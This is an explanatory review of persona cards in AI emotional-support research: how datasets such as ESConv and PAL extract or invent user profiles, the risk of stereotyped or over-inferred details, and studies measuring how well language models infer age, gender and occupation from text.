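# Persona cards in AI emotional support: personalising replies, testing chatbots, and the risk of stereotyped or invented users

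## What is a persona card, and why do emotional support systems use one?

A persona card is a short, structured profile of a person who is looking for emotional support. Researchers who build support chatbots on large language models (the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and similar products) use these cards to fit a chatbot's replies to its user and to define simulated users for testing the chatbot. Some papers call them role cards, profile cards or user cards. The example below is condensed from a card in *From Personas to Talks* by Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025). A language model filled in the card from a written conversation between a lonely student and a stranger with some training in how to help.

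| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Age | Teenage |
| Gender | Unknown |
| Occupation | Student |
| Socio-demographic description | Studies remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Used to have a supportive circle of friends. Has a roommate who is busy with her boyfriend, which makes the isolation worse. |
| Problem | Feels lonely for lack of company and is thinking of leaving school. Wants to get back in touch with friends and cope better. |

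Age, gender and occupation help rule out advice that cannot apply, such as telling this student to talk to a line manager. The description gives the person's circumstances, such as who is around and what has changed lately. The problem field gives the reason for the conversation and what the person hopes to get from it. If a language model plays the student instead of helping the student, it also takes its opening complaint from that field.

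Cheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, describe their chatbot as the first to use personas for emotional support. They use "persona" to mean a user's characteristics, preferences and context, whereas psychologists connect the word with personality and the role a person plays in life. A persona card therefore lists facts and circumstances, such as a course of study, a roommate or a lockdown. Wu and colleagues also attach personality scores to their cards. They get these in a further step, in which a language model uses the description it has already written to answer psychological questionnaires on the person's behalf.

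### The conversation the card is for

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined the emotional support task before persona cards were introduced. In this task, a seeker starts a conversation with a negative emotion, rated from 1 to 5 for intensity, and an underlying problem. The supporter, who may be a person or a chatbot, knows none of this at the start. Over several turns, the supporter has to find out what the problem is, comfort the seeker and help them find something to do about it. The conversation has worked if the emotion is less intense at the end. Liu and colleagues were describing the help that friends, relatives and peers give one another, and they deliberately excluded professional counselling.

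Liu and colleagues started from the psychologist Clara Hill's account of helping skills, which has three stages: exploration, insight and action. They replaced insight with comforting because insight usually means reinterpreting a person's feelings and behaviour for them, which is difficult and risky for an inexperienced helper. They then chose seven of Hill's skills that seemed safe without professional supervision and added a catch-all category, making the eight support strategies that most later work still uses.

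| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably in an open-ended way | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's account more concisely | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names and describes what the seeker feels | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to the seeker's strengths and encourages | 16.1% |
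| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without giving orders | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, resources or answers | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything not covered above | 18.1% |

The shares come from ESConv, a collection of 1,053 conversations that Liu and colleagues gathered from paid online workers. The conversations average about 30 messages. In one conversation, a student whose school has closed without warning initially rates their anxiety at 5. The supporter asks what is wrong, sympathises, says anyone would find this frustrating, and suggests talking to parents or a close friend. By the end, the student rates the anxiety at 2.

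When a supporter uses a strategy matters, as well as which one they choose. Liu and colleagues trained a small chatbot on ESConv and let people talk to it. Participants preferred it overall to the untrained version in 73 of 100 comparisons, and preferred the untrained version in 20. The trained chatbot was also preferred, by 56 to 36, to a version that picked strategies at random but in realistic proportions. A supporter has to know enough about the seeker before a suggestion is useful. Cheng and colleagues explicitly link this to personas, saying that a supporter can suggest something once they have a good picture of the person and should ask questions until then.

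ESConv remains the usual starting point. *FiSMiness* (2025), which proposes a step-by-step way of choosing the next supportive reply, keeps the same task and eight strategies. The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) argues that ESConv does not capture real-world situations or the full range of counselling strategies. Before each conversation, seekers completed a survey in which they chose a problem and an emotion from short lists, rated the emotion's intensity and described their situation in their own words. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the survey did not ask for age, gender or occupation, so anyone who wants these on a persona card has to get them from the conversation or another source.

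### Three uses for the same card

The most direct use of a persona card is to give the supporter information about the person it is helping. Developers give the model the card and the conversation so far, and the model bases its next reply on both, which is called conditioning. In Cheng and colleagues' system, the profile is a growing list of sentences. When a seeker worries about work and then mentions a course of study, a second model adds "I'm studying to be a pharmacist" to the list, which is then used to generate the next reply.

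A language model can also use a card to play the person it describes, creating a simulated seeker. Wu and colleagues started with 1,000 one-line character descriptions, such as a fearless and highly trained athlete, and had a model expand each into a fuller profile. The model then wrote support conversations with these characters as seekers; the athlete might talk about an injury. Researchers use conversations like these to train chatbots. They can also use a simulated seeker to test how well a finished chatbot copes, but in that case the chatbot should not be able to read the card. In Wu and colleagues' synthetic conversations, both sides had access to everything, which they list as a limitation.

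Finally, a system can keep the card and use it in later conversations. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier chatbot, built by Xu and colleagues in 2022, that picked out and stored sentences in which users revealed something about themselves, then drew on them for later replies. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* by Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) gives a mental health chatbot that adapts to a user's previous conversations as a standard example of personalisation. It also separates personalisation for an individual, which needs a good deal of data about that person, from personalisation for a type of user, which developers use when they lack such data. A persona card looks like a record of one person, but a card that lists little more than an age band, a gender and a job describes a type of user.

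The effect of a mistake on the card depends on how the card is used. If the supporter is reading it, a real person gets a reply that doesn't fit them, and if the profile is stored, the mistake can recur in every later conversation until someone notices. Invented details are expected when the card describes a simulated seeker, but the character still needs to behave like the people who will eventually use the chatbot.

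### From product design to language models

Product designers used personas long before chatbot researchers did. In 1983 the software designer Alan Cooper was writing a project management program and interviewed seven or eight likely users, including Kathy, who managed staffing at an advertising agency. While his computer compiled the code, he walked around a golf course, talking aloud as a project manager loosely based on Kathy and demanding features from his program. The essay *Personas and the Role of Design Documentation*, in Boxes and Arrows, reprints his account. Its author adds that most of the personas he had since seen in the profession looked to him like "caricatured wishful thinking".

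Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* spread the persona method in the late 1990s. As Head summarises it in *Personas*, Cooper's rule was that a persona must come from investigation, while its name and personal details are invented to make it more realistic. Pruitt and Grudin's *Personas* (2003) describes a stricter approach at Microsoft, where earlier characters had failed partly because colleagues could not see the data behind them. Pruitt and Grudin gave each persona a master document with footnotes linking its traits to research. They wanted to base every statement on user data or observation, but admitted they had not quite managed it. They also visited real users who broadly matched a persona to check whether the finer details matched too.

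Chatbot researchers took up the word "persona" for a different purpose. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, wanted chatbots that did not contradict themselves from one line to the next. They had online workers invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."). They then paired up other workers, gave each a character to play and asked them to get to know one another. The resulting collection, PERSONA-CHAT, contains nearly 11,000 conversations.

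Zhang and colleagues asked models to pick the true next line of a PERSONA-CHAT conversation from 20 candidates. One of their better models was right 31.8% of the time with no profile, 50.9% with the profile of the person about to speak, and 29.9% with the profile of the other person. They attributed this to the crowdworkers who wrote the conversations tending to talk about themselves. A supporter's card always describes the other person, so the large gain in PERSONA-CHAT is not evidence that such a card will help.

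Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse, going from conversation to profile, and found that a simple program could usually tell which of a set of profiles a speaker had been playing. That opened the way to extracted cards, which a model fills in from an existing conversation or post. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on PERSONA-CHAT to write persona sentences and ran it over ESConv. Three years later, Wu and colleagues instructed a general-purpose model to fill in the cards without any special training. Researchers or clinicians write other cards by hand. There are also generated cards, for which a model makes up the whole person or expands one from a single line.

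Design has moved in the same direction. *Persona-L has Entered the Chat* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets designers talk to generated personas of people with Down syndrome. The team drew on posts from public forums because they feared that a model alone would oversimplify and stereotype groups missing from its training data.

### The case for cards, and the worry

The argument for giving a supporter a card is that general kindness soon stops being enough. Liu and colleagues warn that advice such as going for a walk can offend or even harm a seeker whose situation the supporter has not explored. In a milder example, from the conversation behind the student's card, the human supporter suggested joining a club to meet people, and the student had to explain that the lockdown had stopped the clubs. Cheng and colleagues consider it impractical and unnatural to ask everyone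 to fill in a questionnaire first, so they have a model collect the details during the conversation.

Developers use simulated seekers because testing a chatbot with people takes a lot of work and can be risky. Each of Liu and colleagues' comparisons took 100 conversations with people, and a developer who changes the chatbot has to repeat them. Unproven chatbots also shouldn't be tested on the people who most need support. Cheng and colleagues write that models like theirs should not interact with users who suffer from depression or suicidal thoughts, and they tested their own with paid workers who acted out assigned situations. A simulated seeker can express as much distress as a test requires without anyone being harmed.

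However, a persona card may describe someone who does not exist. This can happen before any model is involved. Liu and colleagues report that 75.2% of ESConv conversations drew on what the seeker was going through at the time, and the survey's only other option was an earlier experience. Cheng and colleagues say that workers in the same collection were asked to imagine a situation and play a seeker in it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and if the second is even partly right, some extracted cards accurately record a role the worker was playing. The model may then add details of its own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a system which misrepresents its user could cause unintended emotional harm.

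One way to judge a card is to sort its details by where they came from. Suppose someone writes, "They've put me on nights again, so I only see my kids at breakfast." The night shifts and the children are stated details. We can infer with reasonable confidence that the writer has a job and that someone else sets the hours, so these are inferred details. If the card also describes the writer as a nurse and single mother in her thirties, those details are invented. They may be true, since many nurses work nights, but nothing in the message supports them. Making claims about a user that the evidence doesn't support is called over-inference, whether or not the claims come from a stereotype.

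The line between what a user states and what a model infers is not always sharp. As an example of an inference, Cheng and colleagues give a user who says "My friend likes to play Frisbee, so do I", from which a model may conclude that the user likes Frisbee, though most readers would say the user had stated this. Their example of a baseless detail is clearer, because the profile reads "I am a plumber" when the seeker has never mentioned a job.

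The student's card has both safe and doubtful entries. The occupation is stated, since the student talks about school. The model entered "unknown" for gender, which is correct because nothing in the conversation settles it. The age is doubtful because the student never gives one. The student has a roommate, has friends at various other schools and wonders about starting again next autumn, but these details fit a 22-year-old as well as a 19-year-old.

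## How are persona cards made, and how much of a card did the person say?

A language model writes most of an extracted card. Researchers give the model a conversation or forum post and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions that lists the card's fields and explains how to fill them in. The card depends on what the seeker said and on what the researchers let the model do when the seeker said nothing about a field.

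### From conversation to card

Wu and colleagues made cards from the conversations in ESConv and from CAMS and Dreaddit, two collections of Reddit posts about stress and mental health. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation or post and fill in the same five fields as on the lonely student's card. They made no cards for supporters, who reveal little about themselves. A language model then removed vague cards, keeping only those with a description that gave a strong sense of who the person was and a problem with a cause and consequences.

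| Source | Cards kept | Age filled in | Gender filled in | Occupation filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 1,155 | 78.0% | 36.1% | 80.2% |
| CAMS | 1,140 | 88.9% | 35.2% | 84.9% |
| Dreaddit | 730 | 62.9% | 41.1% | 74.2% |

The ESConv cards outnumber the 1,053 conversations that Liu and colleagues described in 2021, probably because the public release is larger. *SocialSim* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release has 1,300 conversations.

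The prompt helps explain why some fields are fuller than others. For age, the model chooses between teenage, young, middle-aged, old and "unknown", and for gender between male, female and "unknown". Occupation has no "unknown" option, and if the seeker doesn't mention a job, the model should "create a suitable occupation". It should base the description on the conversation and its own "speculations".

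An occupation on a card is therefore no evidence that the seeker mentioned one. About 35% of the ESConv conversations that Liu and colleagues counted concern a job crisis or academic pressure, where work or study is almost certain to come up. The rest are about depression, breakups and friends, and in those the model was allowed to invent an occupation. It doesn't seem to have done so every time, since a fifth of the ESConv cards have no occupation.

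The "unknown" option had a large effect on gender, which is missing from almost two thirds of the ESConv cards. However, many of the ages on the CAMS cards are probably the model's own estimates. Age appears on 89% of these cards and gender on 35%. Reddit users often give both together in a short tag such as "22F", so if the ages came from tags, gender would appear about as often as age.

The printed prompt also mistakenly asks for the supporter's persona. The rest of the paper makes clear that Wu and colleagues wanted the seeker's, and their sample card describes the seeker, so this may only be a slip in the write-up. Cheng and colleagues found that their extractor itself often confused the seeker's details with the supporter's when it read the whole conversation, so they gave it only the seeker's lines. This removes the context for some answers. If a supporter asks "Are you still at school?"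 and the seeker answers "yes", the extractor gets only the "yes".

Cheng and colleagues were also stricter about guessing. They meant their extractor to use only what the user had said, without assumptions about the user's background or character.

### Leaving fields blank, or filling them all

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) made cards for the simulated seekers that test chatbots in *ESC-Eval*. They took 6,000 conversations and posts from seven existing collections, two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. GPT-4 turned these into 5,696 cards for about $120. For about $70 more, it removed cards that contained emotions but no events, leaving 4,358. People then cut the number to 2,801.

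Ten crowd workers spent about ten days sorting the cards into 37 categories of trouble and grading them as high quality, medium quality or invalid. If one worker chose high and another medium, a third person decided. Zhao and colleagues then checked the results and used the 655 high-quality cards to test 14 chatbots. The English cards graded high or medium total 1,786, which doesn't match the 1,708 English cards they report as having passed the human filter.

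Age, gender and occupation can all be "not mentioned" on these cards. The examples below shorten the problem field, and the public speaking card is translated from Chinese.

| Grade | Age | Gender | Occupation | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Feels hurt and lonely because a friend held a house party without inviting them |
| High | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Resident of an apartment complex | Reported a neighbour's dog for attacking their own. The neighbour faced eviction, and other residents now shun the seeker |
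| High | Young | Not mentioned | University student | Dreads public speaking, partly because of violence at school in childhood |
| Medium | Young | Female | Not mentioned | Can't tell how a male friend feels about her |
| Medium | Young | Female | Not mentioned | Her husband, under his father's influence, plans to leave California against her wishes |
| Invalid | Young | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Anxiety and paranoia are affecting relationships |

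The party guest's card has no demographic details but still gets the top grade, because the grade depends on how much of a story there is, not on age, gender or occupation. A high-quality card needs an event, a cause, a consequence and, if the trouble involves another person, some description of that person.

GPT-4 entered "Resident of an apartment complex" as an occupation, though it should have left that field blank. The detail is probably true, since the whole story is about neighbours. The wife's age is harder to judge. A woman with a husband and a father-in-law isn't necessarily young, and the card includes no reason for the entry. The published grading rules don't require workers to compare a card with its source, so grading can remove a card with too little detail but may well miss a false one.

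The wording of the blank option may also matter. Anyone can check "not mentioned" against the text, but "unknown" depends on how sure the model must be before it answers, which Wu and colleagues' prompt doesn't specify.

Chen and colleagues instead had GPT-4 fill in the missing fields. They made 3,229 cards from PsyQA, a collection of questions posted on a Chinese psychological support platform. Each card has ten fields, including personality, previous attempts to solve the problem and current goals. If a post doesn't give an occupation but the context suggests one, GPT-4 may make "an educated guess", and people then review the result.

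In their sample card, a 32-year-old female software developer asks how to explain sibling love to her children. Her question doesn't indicate her age or job, so those details came either from the longer description she posted with it or from GPT-4. The card doesn't show which. Zhao and colleagues also used PsyQA, so the same post could produce a card with three blanks in one project and one with an exact age and a profession in another.

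### The lockdown student, line by line

Wu and colleagues print the conversation behind the student's card, which makes it possible to trace most of the entries.

| Entry on the card | What the student said | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage | Gave no age, but mentioned a roommate and friends at other schools | Inferred that the person is young; invented that they are under 20 |
| Gender unknown | Nothing about their own gender | Rightly left open |
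| Student | Had been "doing okay in school" | Stated |
| Studies remotely because of the pandemic | School went "virtual", and there was a COVID lockdown | Stated |
| Used to have a supportive circle of friends | Had friends around at home | Friends stated; "supportive" inferred |
| Roommate is busy with her boyfriend | The same, in nearly the same words | Stated |
| The roommate's absence adds to the isolation | The couple go out by themselves, and the student is always alone | Inferred |
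| Lonely for lack of company | "I'm so lonely!" | Stated |
| Thinking of leaving school | Wanted to quit and go home | Stated |
| Wants to reconnect with friends | Liked the idea once the supporter had suggested a video call | Stated, but only midway through |
| Agreeableness 4.0 out of 5, verbal aggressiveness 1.9 | Nothing about either | Estimated from the model's own description |

Most of the card comes from what the student said. The model did not assume the student was a woman because her roommate is, even though college roommates are often of the same sex. But it narrowed the student's age more than necessary, choosing "teenage" when "young" was also on the list.

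The wish to reconnect with friends poses a different problem, because the entry is accurate but belongs to a later point in the conversation. The student came for help with a decision about quitting school. When the supporter proposed a video call with friends from home, the student replied, "I hadn't thought about that!" A card made from the whole conversation mixes how the student was at the start with how they were by the end. This does little harm in Wu and colleagues' study, which used the card to generate a follow-up conversation set three days later. But a simulated seeker based on this card would already know part of the solution, leaving the chatbot under test with less to do.

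The personality scores are furthest from anything the student said. Before the model answers the questionnaires, it expands its own description into a sentence on each of six traits. Wu and colleagues then tell it to answer even if it isn't completely sure, so it can no longer answer "unknown". Any speculation in the description therefore affects the scores, which are reported as decimals. This doesn't settle whether models can estimate personality accurately, but a score of 4.0 suggests much more certainty than the evidence supports.

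The card also has no field for what the student was already doing to cope. The student painted and kept up with schoolwork, which they found easy, and a supporter could use all of this. The painting would have fit in Chen and colleagues' field for previous attempts.

This example is favourable because the model did not have to invent an occupation. If a seeker talked only about a breakup, the model would have to fill in much more of the card.

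### How real are the "real data"?

A persona card can match its source conversation exactly and still not describe a real person. For ESConv, it is still unclear whether seekers were talking about their own lives. Liu and colleagues mention no instruction to imagine a situation, but Cheng and colleagues write that the organisers asked seekers to imagine one. This is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding, because Sahand Sabour and Minlie Huang co-wrote both papers. Some workers may have adapted their own experiences, but neither paper settles the question. Wu and colleagues list "fabricated user needs" among the known weaknesses of crowdsourced conversations, but then describe their source material, including ESConv, as real data.

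Cheng and colleagues add that the organisers told seekers not to give personal information. This makes little difference to a persona card if it meant only names and addresses. But if seekers took it more broadly, ESConv is a poor source of ages and jobs, and when a model fills in an age for 78% of seekers, many of those ages must be guesses.

Liu and colleagues also report only 532 seekers in ESConv, with about two conversations each, so a thousand cards describe fewer than a thousand people. Their quality checks favoured conversations after which the seeker felt better. On average, emotional intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14 in under 23 minutes. Cards from this collection therefore lean towards people a stranger could comfort quickly. Chen and colleagues removed posts about suicide, racial discrimination and professional medical treatment from their source, as well as descriptions of fewer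 than 65 words.

The Reddit posts in CAMS and Dreaddit are more likely to be genuine, since nobody paid people to write them for a dataset. But nobody can check them either, and the reader has only a single post and can't ask the poster questions.

ChatGPT wrote two of Zhao and colleagues' seven sources, ExTES and Smile, which supplied 1,500 of the 6,000 items, including half of the Chinese ones. A third source, Psych8K, began as recordings of real counselling sessions, but ChatGPT processed the transcripts. When GPT-4 extracts a card from an ExTES conversation, it summarises a troubled person ChatGPT invented, so even a "stated" detail that matches the text doesn't describe anyone real. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless describe the finished cards as representing "real-world individuals". Their tables break down the surviving cards by language and category, not by source, so they don't show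 how many of the 655 test cards began with ChatGPT.

### Cards written by clinicians

Researchers can avoid extraction by having experts write the cards. For *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) wanted simulated patients with whom trainees could practise cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on the beliefs behind a person's distress. Privacy rules make real patients' case material hard to obtain, so two clinical psychologists wrote 106 new cases, inspired by GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of transcripts from a library of therapy sessions.

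Each case has eight parts: the patient's relevant history, core beliefs, the rules and attitudes that follow from those beliefs, coping strategies, a situation that triggers distress, and the resulting thoughts, emotions and behaviour. There are no separate fields for age, gender or occupation. The psychologists also marked which of six ways of talking, such as saying very little or agreeing with everything, would fit each patient.

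No patient said what is on these cards, so they count as invented by the standard used for the student's card. Their advantage is that someone with clinical training made the parts fit together. Twenty mental health practitioners talked to the simulated patients and judged them closer to real patients than GPT-4 playing a patient from a general description of depression or anxiety. The general version also lacked the six ways of talking, so the experts' writing may not explain the whole difference.

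Writing cards by hand is slow, and the collection reflects what two psychologists considered realistic. Of the 106 cases, 94 involve a belief that one is helpless, and only 15 involve a belief that one is worthless.

### Real profiles, borrowed troubles

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, used public profiles that people had written about themselves on PersonalityCafe, a forum whose members describe their lives and give their Myers-Briggs personality test result. After removing duplicates and profiles with little information, they had 671 identities for a dataset called KardiaBench. These profiles contain odd combinations of tastes and habits that a model would be unlikely to invent.

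The profiles didn't include a problem to discuss, so Yuan and colleagues took emotional situations from another dataset, EmpatheticDialogues. GPT-4o then played both the user and the supporter. Combining the two sources can produce a user who matches no real person, even if each part may be true of someone. In the example they print, the profile gives the user's relationship status as "Dating", but the situation includes "I'm married". The resulting dataset has 22,080 conversations, and each identity appears in about 33 of them on average.

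Using real profiles also raises a privacy problem. Yuan and colleagues replaced usernames with random identifiers and restrict the data to researchers. But the printed profile still includes a long list of favourite performers and pastimes, along with the titles of the member's posts, and a reader could search for these.

### People made from a single line

Generated cards are the quickest to make and carry no such risk. Wu and colleagues took their one-line characters from Persona Hub, a large collection that Chan and colleagues published in 2024 under a title that mentions a billion personas. A model added an age, a gender, an occupation and some statements that hint at personality. Because the collection is so large, researchers can get cards for athletes, farmers or judges without needing forum posts from them.

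Here the model has to guess the person's trouble from a description of who they are, whereas with an extracted card it is given the trouble and may have to guess who the person is. Wu and colleagues prompt the model to infer from the description what emotional challenges the person might face, which is how the athlete ends up with an injury. Athletes also get divorced and worry about money, but a model that picks a problem to suit the job may leave those out. The problem field can therefore be stereotyped even if every demographic detail is acceptable.

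Generated cards do have one advantage for research. The full profile exists before the conversation, so researchers can compare it with the profile an extractor produces from the conversation. When Wu and colleagues did this, the extracted profiles described the characters as somewhat more emotional and less outgoing than the original profiles did.

### Keeping track of what was added

A card can include details added by a model and still show where each detail came from. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, created simulated psychiatric patients from anonymised health records. A model expands each record into a life story, using personality traits and a social background that the researchers supply. A separate check compares the story with the record and produces a ledger of facts, each labelled as coming from the record, elaborating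 on the diagnosis or filling out the character.

The labels also limit what the model may add. It can fill out a character with non-clinical details, but new material about the illness can only describe how the symptoms feel and affect daily life. If the check finds a problem, the model has one attempt to correct it, and the researchers discard profiles that still contain serious errors. They began with 320 cases and kept 212 profiles.

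Two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients for 30 of these cases, each in two versions. Patients with full profiles averaged 4.50 out of 5 for quality, against 3.83 when the same model worked directly from the health record. Most of the improvement was in how naturally the patients talked and how much they revealed at once. The experts noticed unsupported clinical facts in one interview with the full profiles and two without, too few to show that the ledger prevents invention. Readers can use the ledger to look up where a detail came from, which they can't do with the emotional support cards of Wu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues.

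## How well can a model tell age, gender, occupation or personality from what someone writes?

A persona card entry can be true even if the seeker never stated it. Researchers can only measure how often a model guesses right if they know the writers' age, gender or job. Emotional support datasets such as ESConv don't include these details, so most of the evidence comes from other text, such as forum comments, chat histories and exam answers.

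### Reddit comments, with readers as the answer key

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight facts about each writer. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It scored 97.8% for sex, 78.3% for age, 71.6% for occupation and 62.5% for income. It could use small clues. When a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

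These figures probably overstate how well GPT-4 would fill in a persona card. The researchers didn't know the writers' real ages or jobs, so they read the comments and recorded what they believed, with help from search engines and from the names of the forums, which the models couldn't see. They scored the models only on the 1,066 labels (out of 1,184) that they were at least "quite certain" about. The 97.8% for sex therefore means GPT-4 nearly always agreed with a confident human reader, and a mistake they shared counted as correct. The test also left out facts the readers couldn't judge, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have left those blank.

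Staab and colleagues also tested conversations, which are closer to emotional support. A GPT-4 chatbot tried to draw personal details out of simulated users, also played by GPT-4, who had instructions not to reveal them. It got the users' sex right 67.9% of the time and their age 49.6%.

### Chat histories from people who gave their age

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better data for checking a model's guesses. 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The participants reported their age group in a survey, and the platform that recruited them had their gender on record. The researchers removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, and had the model Llama-3.3-70B guess from the rest.

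| Group | People | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

Together, these rates mean the model got the gender right for about 76% of users and the age group for about 52%. A program that called everyone a man would have scored 66% for gender, and one that put everyone in the 25–34 group would have scored 40% for age.

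The 76% is as high as it is because two thirds of the participants were men. If three quarters of a support service's users were women and the model's accuracy for each gender stayed the same, the overall figure would be about 60%. According to Zaman and Garimella, the model tended to treat technical topics as a sign that the user was a man, so it is more likely to get a woman's gender wrong if she asks about programming than if she doesn't. More messages from her won't necessarily help if they are also about programming. The model also treated an interest in current software as a sign of youth, and it did not correctly identify the age group of any user aged 45 or over.

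Age also took much more text to predict than gender. For half of the users whose gender the model eventually got right, it had settled on the answer within the first 5% of their history. For half of those whose age it got right, it needed up to 70%. A single support conversation is a small sample compared with these histories.

People mention their occupation more often than their age or gender. Zaman and Garimella had a model sort the messages that contained personal information, and 25.1% of these concerned work or education, while only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) had four models infer people's occupations from 50 of their tweets. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well on broad categories, but both got worse when they had to choose between narrower ones. If a person doesn't name their job, "works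 in health care" is therefore a safer guess than "nurse".

*SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found weaker signals in transcribed speech. Models read transcripts of podcast speakers and judged whether two speakers were of the same sex or in the same age group. GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 37.7% for sex when the speakers came from different episodes, against 50% for random guessing, and its results for age were close to random. Some of the failure on age may be due to inaccurate labels, because software had estimated the speakers' ages from their voices and human listeners agreed with those labels only 64% of the time.

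### A teenager who writes like an adult

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested newer models on people who write unlike their age group. A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 each handwrote an answer to an exam question about happiness. The boy wrote formally, calling happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations". The man wanted season tickets for ice hockey. Each model had to match the answers to their writers and, in a separate test, estimate each writer's age without any options to choose from.

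| Model | Answers matched correctly (random guessing: 33%) | Boy's age estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 0% |

An estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Even Claude Fable 5, which almost always matched the boy to his answer, usually got his age wrong when it couldn't rule out the other two people. A model that fills in a persona card doesn't get a shortlist of real people either, but it usually only has to choose an age band.

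The models' stated confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88% but got fewer than a quarter of its matches right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be slightly more confident when wrong, and only Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right. A developer who told a model to leave a field blank when its confidence was low could end up keeping the wrong entries.

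Reminding models that people adapt their writing to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84%, but did not detectably improve the scores of the three weakest models. In 15 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to answer, which would be the right response for a persona card. It sometimes explained that nobody can reliably tell age or gender from an anonymous writing sample.

Lee chose these three texts because they defy expectations, so the percentages don't show how often models misjudge ordinary writers. Lee also didn't compare the models with human readers, many of whom might also take the boy for an adult.

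### The error check on PAL

None of these studies used emotional support conversations. Cheng and colleagues checked the extractor for their chatbot PAL on such conversations, but did not know the seekers' real details. Online workers instead judged 100 randomly chosen outputs, rating 87.3% as reasonable, 8% as contradictory, 4% as hallucinatory and 0.7% as "others". A contradictory output conflicts with the conversation, for example by calling a seeker a woman after he has said he is a man, while a hallucinatory output has no basis in the conversation.

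The percentages are consistent with three judgements per output, or 300 in all. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.458, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cheng and colleagues call this moderate. Because the workers marked most outputs as reasonable, they would have agreed on many of them by chance. The figures imply that when one worker marked an output as wrong, another chose the same kind of error at most about half the time. The true error rate could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than 12%.

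Even if the 87.3% figure is accurate, errors can build up as the profile grows. If each new sentence has an 87.3% chance of being reasonable and errors are independent, a five-sentence profile has about an even chance of containing at least one error.

"Reasonable" is also a lower standard than "true", since a worker can only compare the output with what the seeker wrote. The check also didn't count details that the extractor missed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the extractor can't find everything, because people often reveal things about themselves indirectly.

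### Training an extractor to leave out less

Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Extraction through Semantic Similarity for Emotional Support Conversation Generation*, tried to reduce both missing and false details. Their extractor, PESS, starts from the same kind of language model as PAL's and also learns from PERSONA-CHAT, where each speaker's assigned profile serves as the answer key. PAL's extractor was trained with a single loss, a measure of the model's errors that training is meant to reduce, for the profile as a whole. PESS adds two losses that depend on which sentences are right.

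During training, PESS writes a profile from the speaker's lines. A second model converts each sentence in this profile and in the answer key into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then finds the generated sentence closest in meaning to each answer-key sentence. If their similarity is at least 0.9 (the maximum is 1), the generated sentence counts as consistent. Otherwise, the answer-key sentence counts as missing.

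The completeness loss uses a new target profile containing both the consistent sentences and the missing ones. Most of the loss comes from the missing sentences, because the model already gives the consistent ones a high probability. Training therefore pushes the model to include the missing sentences.

The consistency loss deals with false sentences. For each consistent sentence *i*, it is

−log [ exp(sim(*hᵢ*, *h*)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*hⱼ*, *h*)) ]

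Here *hᵢ* is the model's internal representation of the sentence, *h* is its representation of the true profile, and "sim" measures how similar they are. The sum covers every generated sentence, including false ones. The loss falls when consistent sentences move closer to the true profile and false ones move away from it. Han and colleagues train with the ordinary loss for four passes through the data, then add the two new losses for another four.

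On PERSONA-CHAT, PESS scored slightly higher than PAL's extractor. ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, rose from 42.97 to 44.28, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, rose from 91.60 to 91.84. In one example, where a speaker says they love rap and hip hop, PAL's extractor outputs "Black hair is my favorite color", while PESS outputs that hip hop is the speaker's favourite genre.

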